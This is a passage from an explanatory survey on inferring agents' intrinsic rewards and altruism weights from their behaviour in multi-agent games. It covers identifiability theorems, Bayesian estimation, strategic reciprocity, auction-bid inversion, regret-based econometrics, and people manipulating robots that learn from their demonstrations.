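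Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem extends this to cases where the Observer doesn't know the partners' rewards either. If the Observer sees every agent in two groups that behave differently enough, it can determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. This doesn't take many groups, since three agents in a two-player game can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them.

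The precise condition is that a matrix built from the probabilities of moving between states must have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The Observer calculates these probabilities for each state and action, given how the agent's partners behave. A false reward can go undetected in one group if some potential, a number attached to each state, accounts for the error. To go undetected in both groups, it needs two potentials that account for the same error in every state and for every action. The two potentials consist of 2S numbers, and when the matrix has rank 2S − 1, the only potentials that work in both groups are constant ones, which don't distort the agent's preferences between actions.

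Two groups can have different members and still fail this test if the members behave alike. The test also fails if an agent can't influence even one part of the state, such as the weather or whether it receives a gift, because its actions then don't reveal how much it values that part. The theorem's condition therefore rules out the obstacle that arises in the one-shot donation game, so the theorem doesn't show how to overcome it.

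To see why the condition determines λ, suppose the Observer believes that player 1's altruism weight is 1 when it is really 1/2. Some other error would have to hide this one, and the proof rules out three candidates:

- **Player 1's long-run prospects.** The rank condition allows the Observer's estimate of these to shift only by the same amount in every state. But the error in λ has a larger effect in states where the others do well.
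- **Player 1's own reward.** The correction would have to differ between groups, because the others' rewards and behavior differ. But player 1 has the same intrinsic reward in every group.
- **The others' rewards.** Halving them would exactly offset the doubled λ in player 1's objective, but it would also change what the others should do. A selfish partner who loses 1 by giving does so 27% of the time. If the loss were only 0.5, it would give 38% of the time.

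The first argument assumes that the others' average rewards vary from state to state. If those averages were the same in every state, λ would have no effect on player 1's behavior, and the Observer could not infer it even if the rank condition held.

The third depends on everyone having the same β. Suppose player 1 has β = 2 and λ = 1/2, while its partner has β = 1. Player 1's choices then reflect 2r₁ + r₂. An Observer that assumes β = 1 for both will conclude that player 1's intrinsic reward is 2r₁ and its altruism weight is 1. Player 1 looks twice as altruistic as it is because it chooses more carefully than the Observer assumes. Comparing two agents' rewards is therefore still a problem, since the assumption of a shared β is what puts them on a common scale.

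### Two ways of estimating altruism

In practice, the Observer has only a limited number of recordings and doesn't know β. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this makes the rank condition hard to check, and that an Observer often can't choose who plays with whom. They therefore developed two Bayesian methods that combine recordings from all available groups.

The *direct* method proposes intrinsic rewards and altruism weights for all agents, computes the resulting equilibrium in each group, and calculates the probability of the recorded actions in those equilibria. It averages over possible values of β. The method is slow because it computes so many equilibria.

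The *policy-oriented* method first works out which policies probably produced the recordings. It then judges each candidate set of rewards by how nearly rational those policies are under it. The plausibility of a candidate is proportional to its prior probability times

e^(−c × gap),

where the gap measures how far the policies are from equilibrium and c sets how strictly the Observer expects the agents to be rational. The researchers tried two gaps. The *imitation gap* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy, including the value that the model places on random choice. The *stability gap* compares each agent's policy with the noisy response that the model predicts, given what the others are actually doing.

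Suppose a player gives 73% of the time when a gift costs 1 and is worth 3. With β = 1 and λ = 2/3, the predicted rate is also 73%, so the stability gap is 0. With λ = 0, the predicted rate is 27%, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.46 between the observed and predicted behavior. If c is 10, λ = 0 is then only about 1% as plausible as λ = 2/3, before taking the priors into account. The calculation requires no equilibrium because it takes the other agents' policies as given.

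### Results in random games

The main test used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. The agents' altruism weights were between −5 and 5, and each combination of state and action was intrinsically worth 0 or 1 to an agent. Four agents played in four different groups of three. Each method got 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four groups. The table gives the average squared error in the inferred altruism weights over 10 runs, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

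| Method | One group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 1.431 | 0.392 |
| Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | |
| MA-AIRL | 3.313 | |

With the stability gap, using four groups cut the error in λ by more than 90% and the error in the intrinsic rewards by about 86%. MAMQL and MA-AIRL used the same model of altruism and were given the true β, but the researchers did not extend them to several groups. Their results are comparable only with the single-group results in the first column, where one of the new methods also did worse than guessing.

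The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers all possible rewards, whereas here every method was restricted to rewards between 0 and 1, and its priors favored some rewards over others. But it does show that several groups aren't always necessary. In four-player games with 16 states, the direct method was less reliable and got worse as the number of recordings grew. Inference from a single group was extremely difficult in these games, and five groups made it much easier. Adding more groups had a drawback, since each then had fewer recordings. The direct method was also slow, taking about 6,200 seconds in the main test, compared with 384 for the stability gap.

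Even the best score, 0.024, corresponds to a typical error in λ of about 0.6, if guessing means picking a number at random between −5 and 5. An error of that size could make a selfish player look generous in the donation game, where the threshold for giving is 1/3.

In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that inference was hardest when agents behaved almost randomly or almost deterministically. The results also depended heavily on the prior over rewards, and when it was nearly uniform, the inferred intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. The recordings alone were therefore not enough, even though unlimited observations would be, according to the theorem.

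### Helping a spiteful chef

The second test resembled Overcooked, the cooking game from the earlier work on empowerment. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. Chef 1 got a reward for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. The chefs tended to be slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. One chef could hinder another by blocking the pot. Each method got 1,000 recordings, from either one pair or all three pairs.

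Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with a helper. The helper pursued the inferred reward of the chef it replaced, plus λ times the inferred reward of its partner, with λ from −8 to 8. The partner pursued only its own true reward. The researchers compared how well the partner did with this helper and with one that knew the true rewards. A fourth method copied the recorded behavior.

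| Method | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying | | 0.548 |

The helper that learned from three pairs behaved almost like one that knew the true rewards at every altruism weight, although it had only seen selfish or spiteful chefs. With MAMQL, raising the helper's altruism weight did not help its partner and sometimes left the partner worse off.

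If an Observer sees a chef blocking the pot and infers that the chef likes the pot blocked, a kind helper will block it too. A higher altruism weight makes the problem worse, because the mistaken part of the helper's objective then counts for more. At λ = 8, the partner's inferred reward counts eight times as much as the helper's own.

This is strong evidence that the separation matters, but only for simulated chefs that fit the model. The researchers generated the chefs' behavior from the kind of noisy equilibrium that the stability gap is based on. Each chef had a fixed altruism weight and knew the others' rewards.

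### When the model's assumptions fail

Assuming that agents know one another's rewards means assuming that they have already solved the Observer's problem. If they haven't, an Observer that makes this assumption can mistake ignorance for malice. Suppose player 1 has an altruism weight of 1 and believes that a transfusion is worth 3 to player 2, when it is really worth −3. Player 1 then values giving at 3 − 1 = 2, so with β = 1 it gives 88% of the time. An Observer that knows the true effect, and assumes that player 1 does too, will solve −3λ − 1 = 2 and wrongly infer that player 1 is spiteful, with an altruism weight of −1.

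Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent cares equally about everyone it meets. They do this to keep the setting simple, and say their model could do without it. But the method relies on comparing groups, and most people care more about some partners than others. Suppose a mother has an altruism weight of 1 toward her child and 0 toward a stranger, and a gift would be worth 3 to either. With β = 1, she gives to the child 88% of the time and to the stranger 27% of the time. If the Observer assumes the same weight for both, it can explain her choices by concluding that the stranger gains nothing from the gift. The stranger's own behavior may contradict this, and the Observer must then compromise on estimates that may be wrong about all three people. Adding more groups won't correct the error if the mother's concern differs in those groups too.

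Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the agent's own action is less restrictive. The researchers point out that the state can record anything that depends on several agents' actions, as it does for gifts. But recording more adds states, and their kitchen was already the largest that fit in their computer's memory.

Finally, they state that a quantal response equilibrium is unique for given rewards, citing a paper on competition between agents. This is not true in general. Suppose two players each choose between the library and the café, and each gets 1 if they meet. At β = 3, there are three equilibria: each player goes to the library 93% of the time, each goes to the café 93% of the time, or each goes to either place half the time. This game has several equilibria whenever β times the value of meeting is above 2.

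Neither the theorem's proof nor the stability gap depends on the equilibrium being unique. The proof starts from the policies that the agents actually follow, and the gap is zero in all three equilibria. The direct method, however, will reject two players' true rewards if it computes the café equilibrium when they always meet in the library. Multiple equilibria also make it harder to predict what a new group will do, even for an Observer that knows everyone's rewards.

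### How economists measure social preferences

Behavioral economists usually pay participants known amounts so that they don't have to infer intrinsic rewards and concern for others is the main unknown. In the donation game, an experimenter could vary the benefit b while holding the cost at 1. A participant who keeps when b is 2 but gives when b is 4 has an altruism weight between 1/4 and 1/2. If the players never meet again, the experimenter can also rule out giving now in order to receive later.

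Similar games can measure spite. A participant who pays 1 to take 3 away from someone else has an altruism weight below −1/3. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes several such games, including money-burning games and one called Joy of Destruction. It distinguishes basic spite from altruistic punishment, in which people pay to punish someone for violating a social norm. A single altruism weight can't represent this distinction, since both appear as a negative λ.

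*Understanding social preferences with simple tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) used a model in which the weight a person puts on another's payoff depends on which of them is ahead. According to Villin and Dimitrakakis's summary, it found that people tend to increase the total payoff even at a personal cost. Later estimates also suggest that a single weight is not enough. In the dictator games of Stanley and colleagues, choosers' dislike of being ahead was much stronger than their altruism. An Observer that fitted a single λ to such a person would find them generous in groups where they were ahead and nearly selfish in groups where they were behind.

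The economists' method has its own problem of scale, because the experimenter controls how much money each participant gets but not what the money is worth to them. If a participant with an altruism weight of 1/4 believes a dollar is worth twice as much to a poorer partner as to themselves, they will choose as though their weight were 1/2. The method is also hard to apply outside the laboratory, where nobody has fixed the payoffs in advance.

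The two approaches could still help each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis start by treating all altruism weights between −5 and 5 as equally likely, which implies that 40% of people would rather see a partner lose a point than gain one themselves. They suggest using a more informative prior when data are available, and laboratory games could supply the data. But the Observer would still need to watch a second group, because even if it knew every λ exactly, watching one group would determine the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping.

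## What if the observed agent is cooperating or holding out for strategic reasons?

Outside the laboratory, most agents meet again, and they choose their actions partly based on how they expect others to respond. Their behavior therefore depends on both what they want and what they expect to get in return.

Suppose player 1 gives in every round of the repeated donation game until player 2 keeps once, and never gives again after that. A selfish player 2 can keep now, which brings it b once and nothing afterwards, or it can give in every round and get b − c each time. Giving is at least as good if

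(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which simplifies to γ ≥ c/b.

An altruistic player 2 that plays only one round gives if λb ≥ c, or λ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the thresholds for λ and γ are both 1/3. They match because in both cases player 2 gives up c for a discounted benefit. The selfish player multiplies b by γ because the benefit comes a round later, and the altruist multiplies b by λ because the benefit goes to somebody else.

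We can't tell why player 2 gives just by counting how often it does. The selfish player 2 from earlier, with γ = 0.9 and a partner that copied its last choice, gave 85% of the time. A player 2 with λ = 0.9 that ignored the future would give equally often, as would one with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.48. But if a stranger arrives for a single round, the selfish player 2 gives 27% of the time, while the one with λ = 0.9 still gives 85%.

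### Taking away the future

An Observer can separate the motives by finding a situation in which giving brings nothing later, such as a round that everybody knows is the last or a meeting with an anonymous partner. It can also watch what player 2 does after its partner has kept. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, list four ways in which a player who moves second might respond:

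| Strategy | Partner gave, more rounds to come | Partner kept, more rounds to come | Partner gave, last round | Partner kept, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Unconditional cooperation | Give | Give | Give | Give |
| Reputation building | Give | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Strong reciprocity | Give | Keep | Give | Keep |

Player 2's response to a partner who kept distinguishes only unconditional cooperation from the two conditional strategies. The Observer needs to see a last round in which the partner gave to tell those two apart. A strong reciprocator returns the gift in that round even though it has nothing more to gain. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, a strong reciprocator treats partners differently depending on how they behave, so no single altruism weight describes it.

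Cooperation usually drops sharply toward the end of an ordinary repeated game. This drop is weaker evidence of strategic cooperation than it seems, because strong reciprocators may also stop cooperating when they expect their partners to stop. Comparing how people treat regular partners and strangers has the same weakness, since a reciprocator may expect less cooperation from strangers.

Reuben and Suetens removed this uncertainty in an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that could end after any round. Before knowing whether a round was the last, the first mover chose one action in case it was and one in case it wasn't. The second mover chose a response to each possible action in each case, making four choices in all. The players then learned whether the game was over and saw only the choice their partner had made for that outcome. Because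 each of the second mover's choices was a response to a known action, it could not depend on a guess about what the first mover had done.

The researchers also set the chance of another round so low that two players who knew each other to be rational and selfish could not have sustained cooperation. For the donation game, the limit they used is again c/b, with that chance in place of γ. A selfish player could still gain by cooperating, but only if it thought its partner might be a strong reciprocator.

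Most of the cooperation was strategic. Individuals tended to keep the same kind of motive from round to round, and people in control groups, who did not have to choose in advance for every case, behaved similarly. The result applies best to second movers. Reuben and Suetens acknowledge that they could not fully identify the motives of first movers, whose choices depended on their expectations. Their earlier working paper, *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation*, reports that strategic motives were the most common in two different groups of participants.

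Another way to rule out the prospect of future rewards is to measure generosity in a separate game. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber-Almenberg, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had the same people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, where the recipient cannot respond. People who gave more as dictators also cooperated more in the repeated game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could, giving and cooperation were not correlated. This makes sense if both selfish and generous people cooperate when it benefits them. An Observer looking for altruism should therefore give more weight to cooperation that doesn't benefit the cooperator. Dreber-Almenberg and colleagues also found that a wish for more money explained each of the common strategies at least as well as inequity aversion or concern for the total payoff did.

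Even the order of moves can make people look more or less altruistic. *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, by Ghidoni and Suetens, compares repeated games in which players move at the same time with ones in which they take turns. Cooperation can be an equilibrium under the same conditions in both. But taking turns raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentive to cooperate was intermediate, and made little difference when it was very low or very high. If taking turns raised the rate of giving in the donation game from 30% to 70%, an Observer that assumed β = 1 and ignored the future would raise its estimate of λ from 0.05 to 0.62, although the players' preferences had not changed.

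### What reciprocity says about the value of a gift

Strategic behavior can also help the Observer, because it is evidence of how much player 2 values receiving a gift, the non-strategic component that one-shot choices don't reveal. If a selfish player 2 gives only as long as its partner does, receiving a gift must be worth at least c/γ to it. With c = 1, that minimum is 1.11 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5.

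The Observer can narrow the range by watching whether player 2 gives at different costs. If player 2 has γ = 0.9 and gives so that its partner will continue giving when c is 2, but not when c is 3, a gift is worth between 2.22 and 3.33 to it. The upper limit holds only if player 2 knew that its partner would continue giving in return, because a player 2 that expects its partner to keep no matter what will also keep, however much it wants the gifts.

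Player 2's motive determines whose benefit the Observer has measured. Suppose player 2 gives up 1 to make a gift. If it is selfish with γ = 0.5, *player 2* must get at least 2 from the gifts it receives. If it is an altruist with λ = 0.5 playing a single round, it must think *player 1* gets at least 2 from the gift. A helper that confuses the two motives could supply gifts to the wrong player.

### Holding out for a better offer

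Agents can also withhold things for strategic reasons. Suppose player 2 owns a bicycle that is worth 1 to it. Player 1 offers 2, and player 2 expects an offer of 3 in the next round. Player 2 would gain 1 by selling now and 2γ by waiting, so it refuses if γ is above 1/2. An Observer who thinks that player 2 considers only the present offer will conclude that the bicycle is worth more than 2 to it. With γ = 0.9, player 2 would refuse even if the bicycle were worth nothing to it, since 0.9 × 3 is more than 2.

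A seller that holds out therefore looks as though it cares more about what it has. But someone who urgently needs money has a low γ and may accept the first offer, so a helper that treats holding out as a sign of need will favor people who can wait. As with giving, a known last round makes it possible to tell the explanations apart, because player 2 can't expect a better offer then and will sell for 2 unless it values the bicycle at more than that.

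Drivers hold out when they keep going and leave the other driver to brake. Suppose keeping going is worth 2 to a driver if the other car yields and −K if they collide, while braking is worth 0. If the driver thinks the other car will yield with probability p, keeping going is worthwhile when K is at most 2p/(1 − p). An observer who sees the driver keep going and assumes that p is 60% will conclude that K is at most 3. But a driver with the right of way may be 95% sure that the other will yield, in which case K could be as high as 38.

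*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) shows how much such assumptions matter with real traffic. The researchers inferred drivers' rewards from 30 encounters between pairs of drivers where one lane merged into another, then tested the results on 15 more. Each reward was a weighted sum of safety, comfort and progress. Their own method infers how many steps ahead each driver reasons about the other. They compared it with a method that assumes everyone reasons one step ahead, and with one that assigns leader and follower roles in advance.

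| Method | What the merging driver cares about | What the driver with right of way cares about | Accuracy in reproducing who yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers each driver's depth of reasoning | Progress, comfort and safety | Mostly progress and comfort | 93% |
| Assumes one step for everyone | Mostly safety and comfort | Mostly safety and comfort | 73% |
| Assigns leader and follower | Mostly safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others | 60% |

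The first method reproduced the drivers' behavior best, but nobody knows their true rewards. Tian and colleagues find the low weight it gives to safety plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But that explanation is about what drivers expect of one another, and a driver who relies on others to brake may fear a collision as much as anyone. Watching the same people both merging and holding the right of way would test whether the low weight is a real preference, because a driver who cared less about safety would also take more risks when merging.

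Tian and colleagues also assume that each driver's depth of reasoning stays the same throughout an encounter. They noticed in the traffic data that drivers may compete briefly at the start to dominate the interaction, but their method cannot represent this competition.

### Working back from a bid to a value

If the Observer knows the rules of the game well enough, it can sometimes undo a strategic distortion exactly. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A winner that bid the item's full value would gain nothing, so bidders bid less. Suppose there are two selfish bidders, and each knows its own value, v, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If one bidder does this, the other wins with probability 2x by bidding x, for an average gain of 2x(v − x), which is highest when x is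 v/2. The Observer can therefore double a bid to recover the bidder's value, so a bid of 0.4 means a value of 0.8.

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong showed in 2000 how to invert bids in first-price auctions without knowing the distribution of values in advance. Let W(x) be the probability that a bid of x wins, and let W′(x) be the rate at which this probability rises with the bid. If a bidder raises its bid slightly, it gains (v − x)W′(x) from winning more often and loses W(x) from paying more when it would have won anyway. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss, so

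v = x + W(x)/W′(x).

The Observer can estimate W by counting how often a bid of x would have beaten the rival bids in past auctions. In the example, a bid of 0.4 wins 80% of the time and a bid of 0.41 wins 82% of the time. W is therefore 0.8 and W′ is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which gives v = 0.4 + 0.8/2 = 0.8 again. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) describes a version of this by Athey and Nekipelov for advertising auctions, where the value of a click is the extra amount the bidder would pay with a slightly higher bid, divided by the extra clicks the bidder would get.

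This works so well because a bidder can choose from many closely spaced bids, and a higher value leads to a higher bid. A player of the donation game can only give or keep, so each choice is consistent with a range of values.

The inversion also depends on the bidder's motives. If both bidders dislike risk and value each gain at its square root, they bid two thirds of their values, so a bid of 0.4 means a value of 0.6. The formula also holds only if the loser doesn't care what the winner gets. Against a selfish rival that bids half its value, a spiteful bidder with λ = −1/2 bids 0.4 for an item worth 0.6 to it, because it also gains by keeping the rival from winning. A kind bidder with λ = 1/2 makes the same bid for an item worth 1. An Observer who assumes that everyone is selfish and indifferent to risk will infer a value of 0.8 in all three cases.

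Finally, bidders must know how likely each bid is to win and choose their best bid accordingly. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) doubt that this holds in many real markets, where finding an equilibrium may require too much computation or information about the other bidders. Repeated games also usually have more than one equilibrium, which makes it much harder to infer what players want from their behavior, so economists often assume that players follow a particular kind of equilibrium.

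An observer can make weaker assumptions and accept a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. Nekipelov and colleagues describe work by Haile and Tamer (2003), who assume only that bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them, and that those who drop out value it at less than the bid that made them drop out. These assumptions often produce very wide ranges.

### Bidders who are still learning

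Nekipelov and colleagues instead assume that bidders learn well enough to end up with little regret. A bidder's regret is how much more it could have earned by making the same bid every time, if everyone else's bids had stayed the same. Each value the bidder might place on what is being sold implies a certain amount of regret. The result is a set of pairs, each matching a possible value with that amount of regret or any larger amount.

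Suppose an advertiser bids repeatedly for a place beside search results and pays for each click. A lower fixed bid would have lost it 20 clicks and saved 30 points, while a higher one would have gained it 20 clicks for 50 more points. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between 1.5 and 2.5 points to it. If it has up to 10 points of regret, the range widens to between 1 and 3. Considering more alternative bids can narrow the range. If no value is left, the advertiser must have had more regret than the Observer allowed.

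Under fairly weak conditions, as the number of auctions grows, the error of a method that doesn't assume an equilibrium shrinks almost as fast as the error of one that does.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, using nine accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For each advertisement, they chose the value that implied the least regret relative to the best possible payoff. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of this value. Regret was almost zero for around 30% of the advertisements in an account, and was spread fairly evenly up to about 40% for the rest. The researchers interpret the higher regret as a sign that the bidders were still learning. They could not check the inferred values because only the advertisers knew the real ones.

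Nisan and Noti could check inferred values against the true ones because they assigned the true values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people in groups of five took part in 1,500 simulated advertising auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more and more often.

Half of the groups used the payment rule common among search engines, under which bidding one's true value is not always best. In these groups, the regret method had an error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for a method that assumes an equilibrium and 30.6% for one that assumes a best response. Only the difference from the best-response method was statistically significant. In the other groups, which used a rule that makes it best to bid one's true value, the regret method and averaging each player's bids both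 had an error of 23.4%.

The errors depended on how much a click was worth to the player. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. Players with low values do best by accepting the worst places on the page, and Nisan and Noti suggest that this frustrates them, so they keep trying to win. Under the usual payment rule, the regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of the true value on average, or almost 29 for a click worth 21. A helper that relied on these estimates would give too much to the people who benefit least. Since the experimenters assigned the values at random, differences in personality can't explain the pattern.

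An observer that knew the average bias could correct for it, but outside an experiment it usually doesn't know the bias. Nisan and Noti also averaged over all possible values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. This significantly improved the estimates and didn't require knowing the true values.

In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) tested how well such methods predict bids in real Bing auctions. Methods based on regret did better than those that assumed bidders always respond optimally to the competition. Predictions improved further when the model allowed for bidders valuing visibility as well as clicks. An Observer who assumed that advertisers want only clicks would have attributed the effect of that preference on bids to something else.

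Regret of this kind is the wrong standard for reciprocity, because it holds the other players' actions fixed. Suppose both players of the donation game give for 100 rounds, and each would have stopped giving if the other had kept. Player 2 earns 200 points. If it had always kept and player 1 had still given every time, it would have earned 300, so its regret is 100. An Observer who assumes that player 2 has no regret must conclude that player 2 loses nothing by giving. But player 1 would have stopped after the first round, and player 2 would have earned only 3 points. *Policy regret* corrects this by replaying the game from the start under each alternative, with the other players reacting to it. To use it, the Observer has to know how player 1 would have reacted.

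### What a learner's choices can and cannot settle

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an Observer can infer in general from an agent that is still finding out what is good for it. One of their examples is a film recommender serving someone who is trying different genres. The Observer sees what the learner does, but not the rewards it gets.

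They first consider a learner whose total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The Observer can then find good actions by always guessing that the learner's last action is the best one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total compared with the best action. If f(T) is √T, that is at most 101 points over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 points per round. In environments with several states, they use policy regret. The Observer then repeats what the learner last did in each state, and the number of states replaces the 1 in the bound.

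Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the full reward of such a learner. Someone who always watches thrillers has no regret whether they much prefer thrillers or like all genres equally, so their choices don't reveal how much they like the other genres. Any guess about those genres will be wrong by at least some fixed amount in one of these cases, however long the Observer watches. This matters for a helper when the favorite is unavailable and it has to choose between the second and third best.

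A learner that keeps making noisy choices gives the Observer more information. In the second model, the learner chooses with a known β according to its current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the true values. The Observer counts how often the learner chooses each action and inverts the frequencies, as in the 100 donation games.

Suppose one option is better than another by 1, and β is 1. For the first 100 rounds, the learner thinks they are equal and chooses each half the time. It then discovers the difference and chooses the better option 73% of the time. The Observer infers a difference of about 0 after 100 rounds, 0.89 after 1,000, and 0.99 after 10,000. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the Observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per round approaches zero. The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action,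 and it is weak if some actions are rare. In environments with several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate reward.

The Observer also has to fix the sum of the rewards in advance, so it can't tell how well off the learner is overall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for other measures of error, such as how well the inferred reward predicts the learner's eventual choices.

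Their impossibility result is compatible with the auction studies, which infer values from bidders with little regret. The rules of those auctions determine the whole reward except for one number, the value of a click, and every alternative bid gives evidence about that number. In the general problem, each action's reward is a separate unknown, so an action the learner never takes can have any reward up to that of the best action.

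Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees also apply only to a learner in an environment whose rules stay the same. If player 1 is learning too, the consequences of player 2's actions may keep changing. If player 2 gives more and more often, it may have discovered that it likes giving, or it may have noticed that player 1 has started to return its gifts.

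## What if the observed agent acts so as to shape what is inferred about it?

We saw earlier that if player 1 gives only for benefits above 5, player 2 gains by claiming that a gift worth 3 to it is worth 6. Player 2 can also exaggerate through its behavior. If it gives up 6 to travel to the clinic, player 1 will conclude that the gift is worth at least 6. Player 2 would lose by doing this for a single gift, but if player 1 relies on its conclusion for the next ten rounds, player 2 gets gifts worth 30 in total.

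Player 2 makes its journey to shape what is inferred from it, whereas a seller who holds out for a better offer influences an Observer's conclusions only as a side effect. Any Observer who acts on what it infers gives the observed agent a reason to act as Player 2 does. Whether the Observer ends up better or worse informed depends on whether it and the observed agent want the same outcome.

### Teaching an Observer that wants to help

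*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an Observer with no interests of its own. The Observer is a robot in a Markov game with a human. Both get the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. If the robot infers that the human wants coffee, it tries to get them coffee rather than coming to want coffee itself.

In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most at that moment.

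| Human makes | Value | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would be best if the robot weren't there. But by making one of each, the human gives up 0.02, improves the robot's estimate and gains 4.1. By the same calculation, one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

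An Observer that ignores teaching will therefore take one of each as proof that the human values the two items equally. This does no harm in the example, since 50 of each is still the robot's best choice. But the Observer will be too certain that the values are equal, and may not ask before a decision where a small difference matters. Other lessons are easier to misread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a person who shows a robot where the spare coffee is. An Observer that assumes efficient behavior might conclude that the person enjoys going to the cupboard.

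They tested teaching in simulation, with a human who steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. The robot used *maximum-entropy IRL*, which assumes that paths with higher total reward are more likely, and finds the reward that makes the observed paths most probable. A human who maximized reward during the demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who was teaching also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, teaching led to significantly better estimates of the reward and a smaller loss of reward.

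The robot in this experiment didn't know it was being taught. The improvement came from a simulated human who knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. The improvement was greatest when the robot assumed a moderate β. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from any path, and at a very high β many different rewards lead to the same path, so the human can't signal which is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behavior to teach.

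### Exaggerating to an Observer that compromises

People who share an Observer may want it to do different things. Suppose Ana and Ben share a living room. Ana's ideal temperature is 20 °C and Ben's is 24 °C. The Observer sees how warm each keeps their own bedroom, takes this as their ideal, and sets the living room to the average. If both keep their bedrooms at their ideal temperatures, the Observer sets the living room to 22 °C.

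If Ana keeps her bedroom at 16 instead, the average is 20, which is what she wants. To find this temperature, she doubles her ideal and subtracts Ben's bedroom temperature: 2 × 20 − 24 = 16. Ben can do the same. His best response to 16 is 2 × 24 − 16 = 32, Ana's best response to 32 is 8, and so on.

If they care only about the living room, they stop when they reach the limits of their heating. With limits of 10 and 32, Ana's bedroom ends up at 10 and Ben's at 32, and the living room is at 21. The same thing would happen if Ben's ideal were 30. The Observer learns which of them wants the living room warmer but nothing about how warm, and the limits of the heating determine the room's temperature.

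Concern for others reduces the exaggeration. Suppose each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, and Ana gives Ben's loss an altruism weight of λ. She then wants the living room at (20 + 24λ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 this is 22, so if Ben is honest, she has no reason to exaggerate. At λ = 1/3 it is 21, so she keeps her bedroom at 18. An Observer that assumes her bedroom is at her ideal temperature will be wrong by 2 degrees, even though she gives Ben's loss some weight.

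### Learning from several people at once

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this conflict in general in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Several people with private rewards each demonstrate what they want, and then a robot acts to maximize their total reward. Each person cares about the reward from both their own demonstration and the robot's later actions.

"Multi-Principal Assistance Games" applies a theorem about voting that Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care little enough about what they gain or lose while demonstrating, a deterministic rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person decides the outcome or the robot considers only two outcomes. Any other deterministic rule sometimes gives people a reason to adjust their behavior to what the others demonstrate.

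Fickinger and colleagues prove that people can manipulate a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies maximum-entropy IRL. When rewards are weighted sums of features, this method finds weights whose predicted feature totals match the average totals in the demonstrations. A person can therefore do what Ana did. If there are two people, one of them can double the feature totals they want from the robot, subtract the other person's totals, and demonstrate whatever comes closest to the result.

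The researchers tried this on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person's weights were 1, 0 and 0, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person's weights were 0, 0 and 1, so that the two had no interests in common, the second did better with a misleading path. An Observer therefore can't permanently classify people as honest or dishonest, since the same person may be either, depending on the other person's interests.

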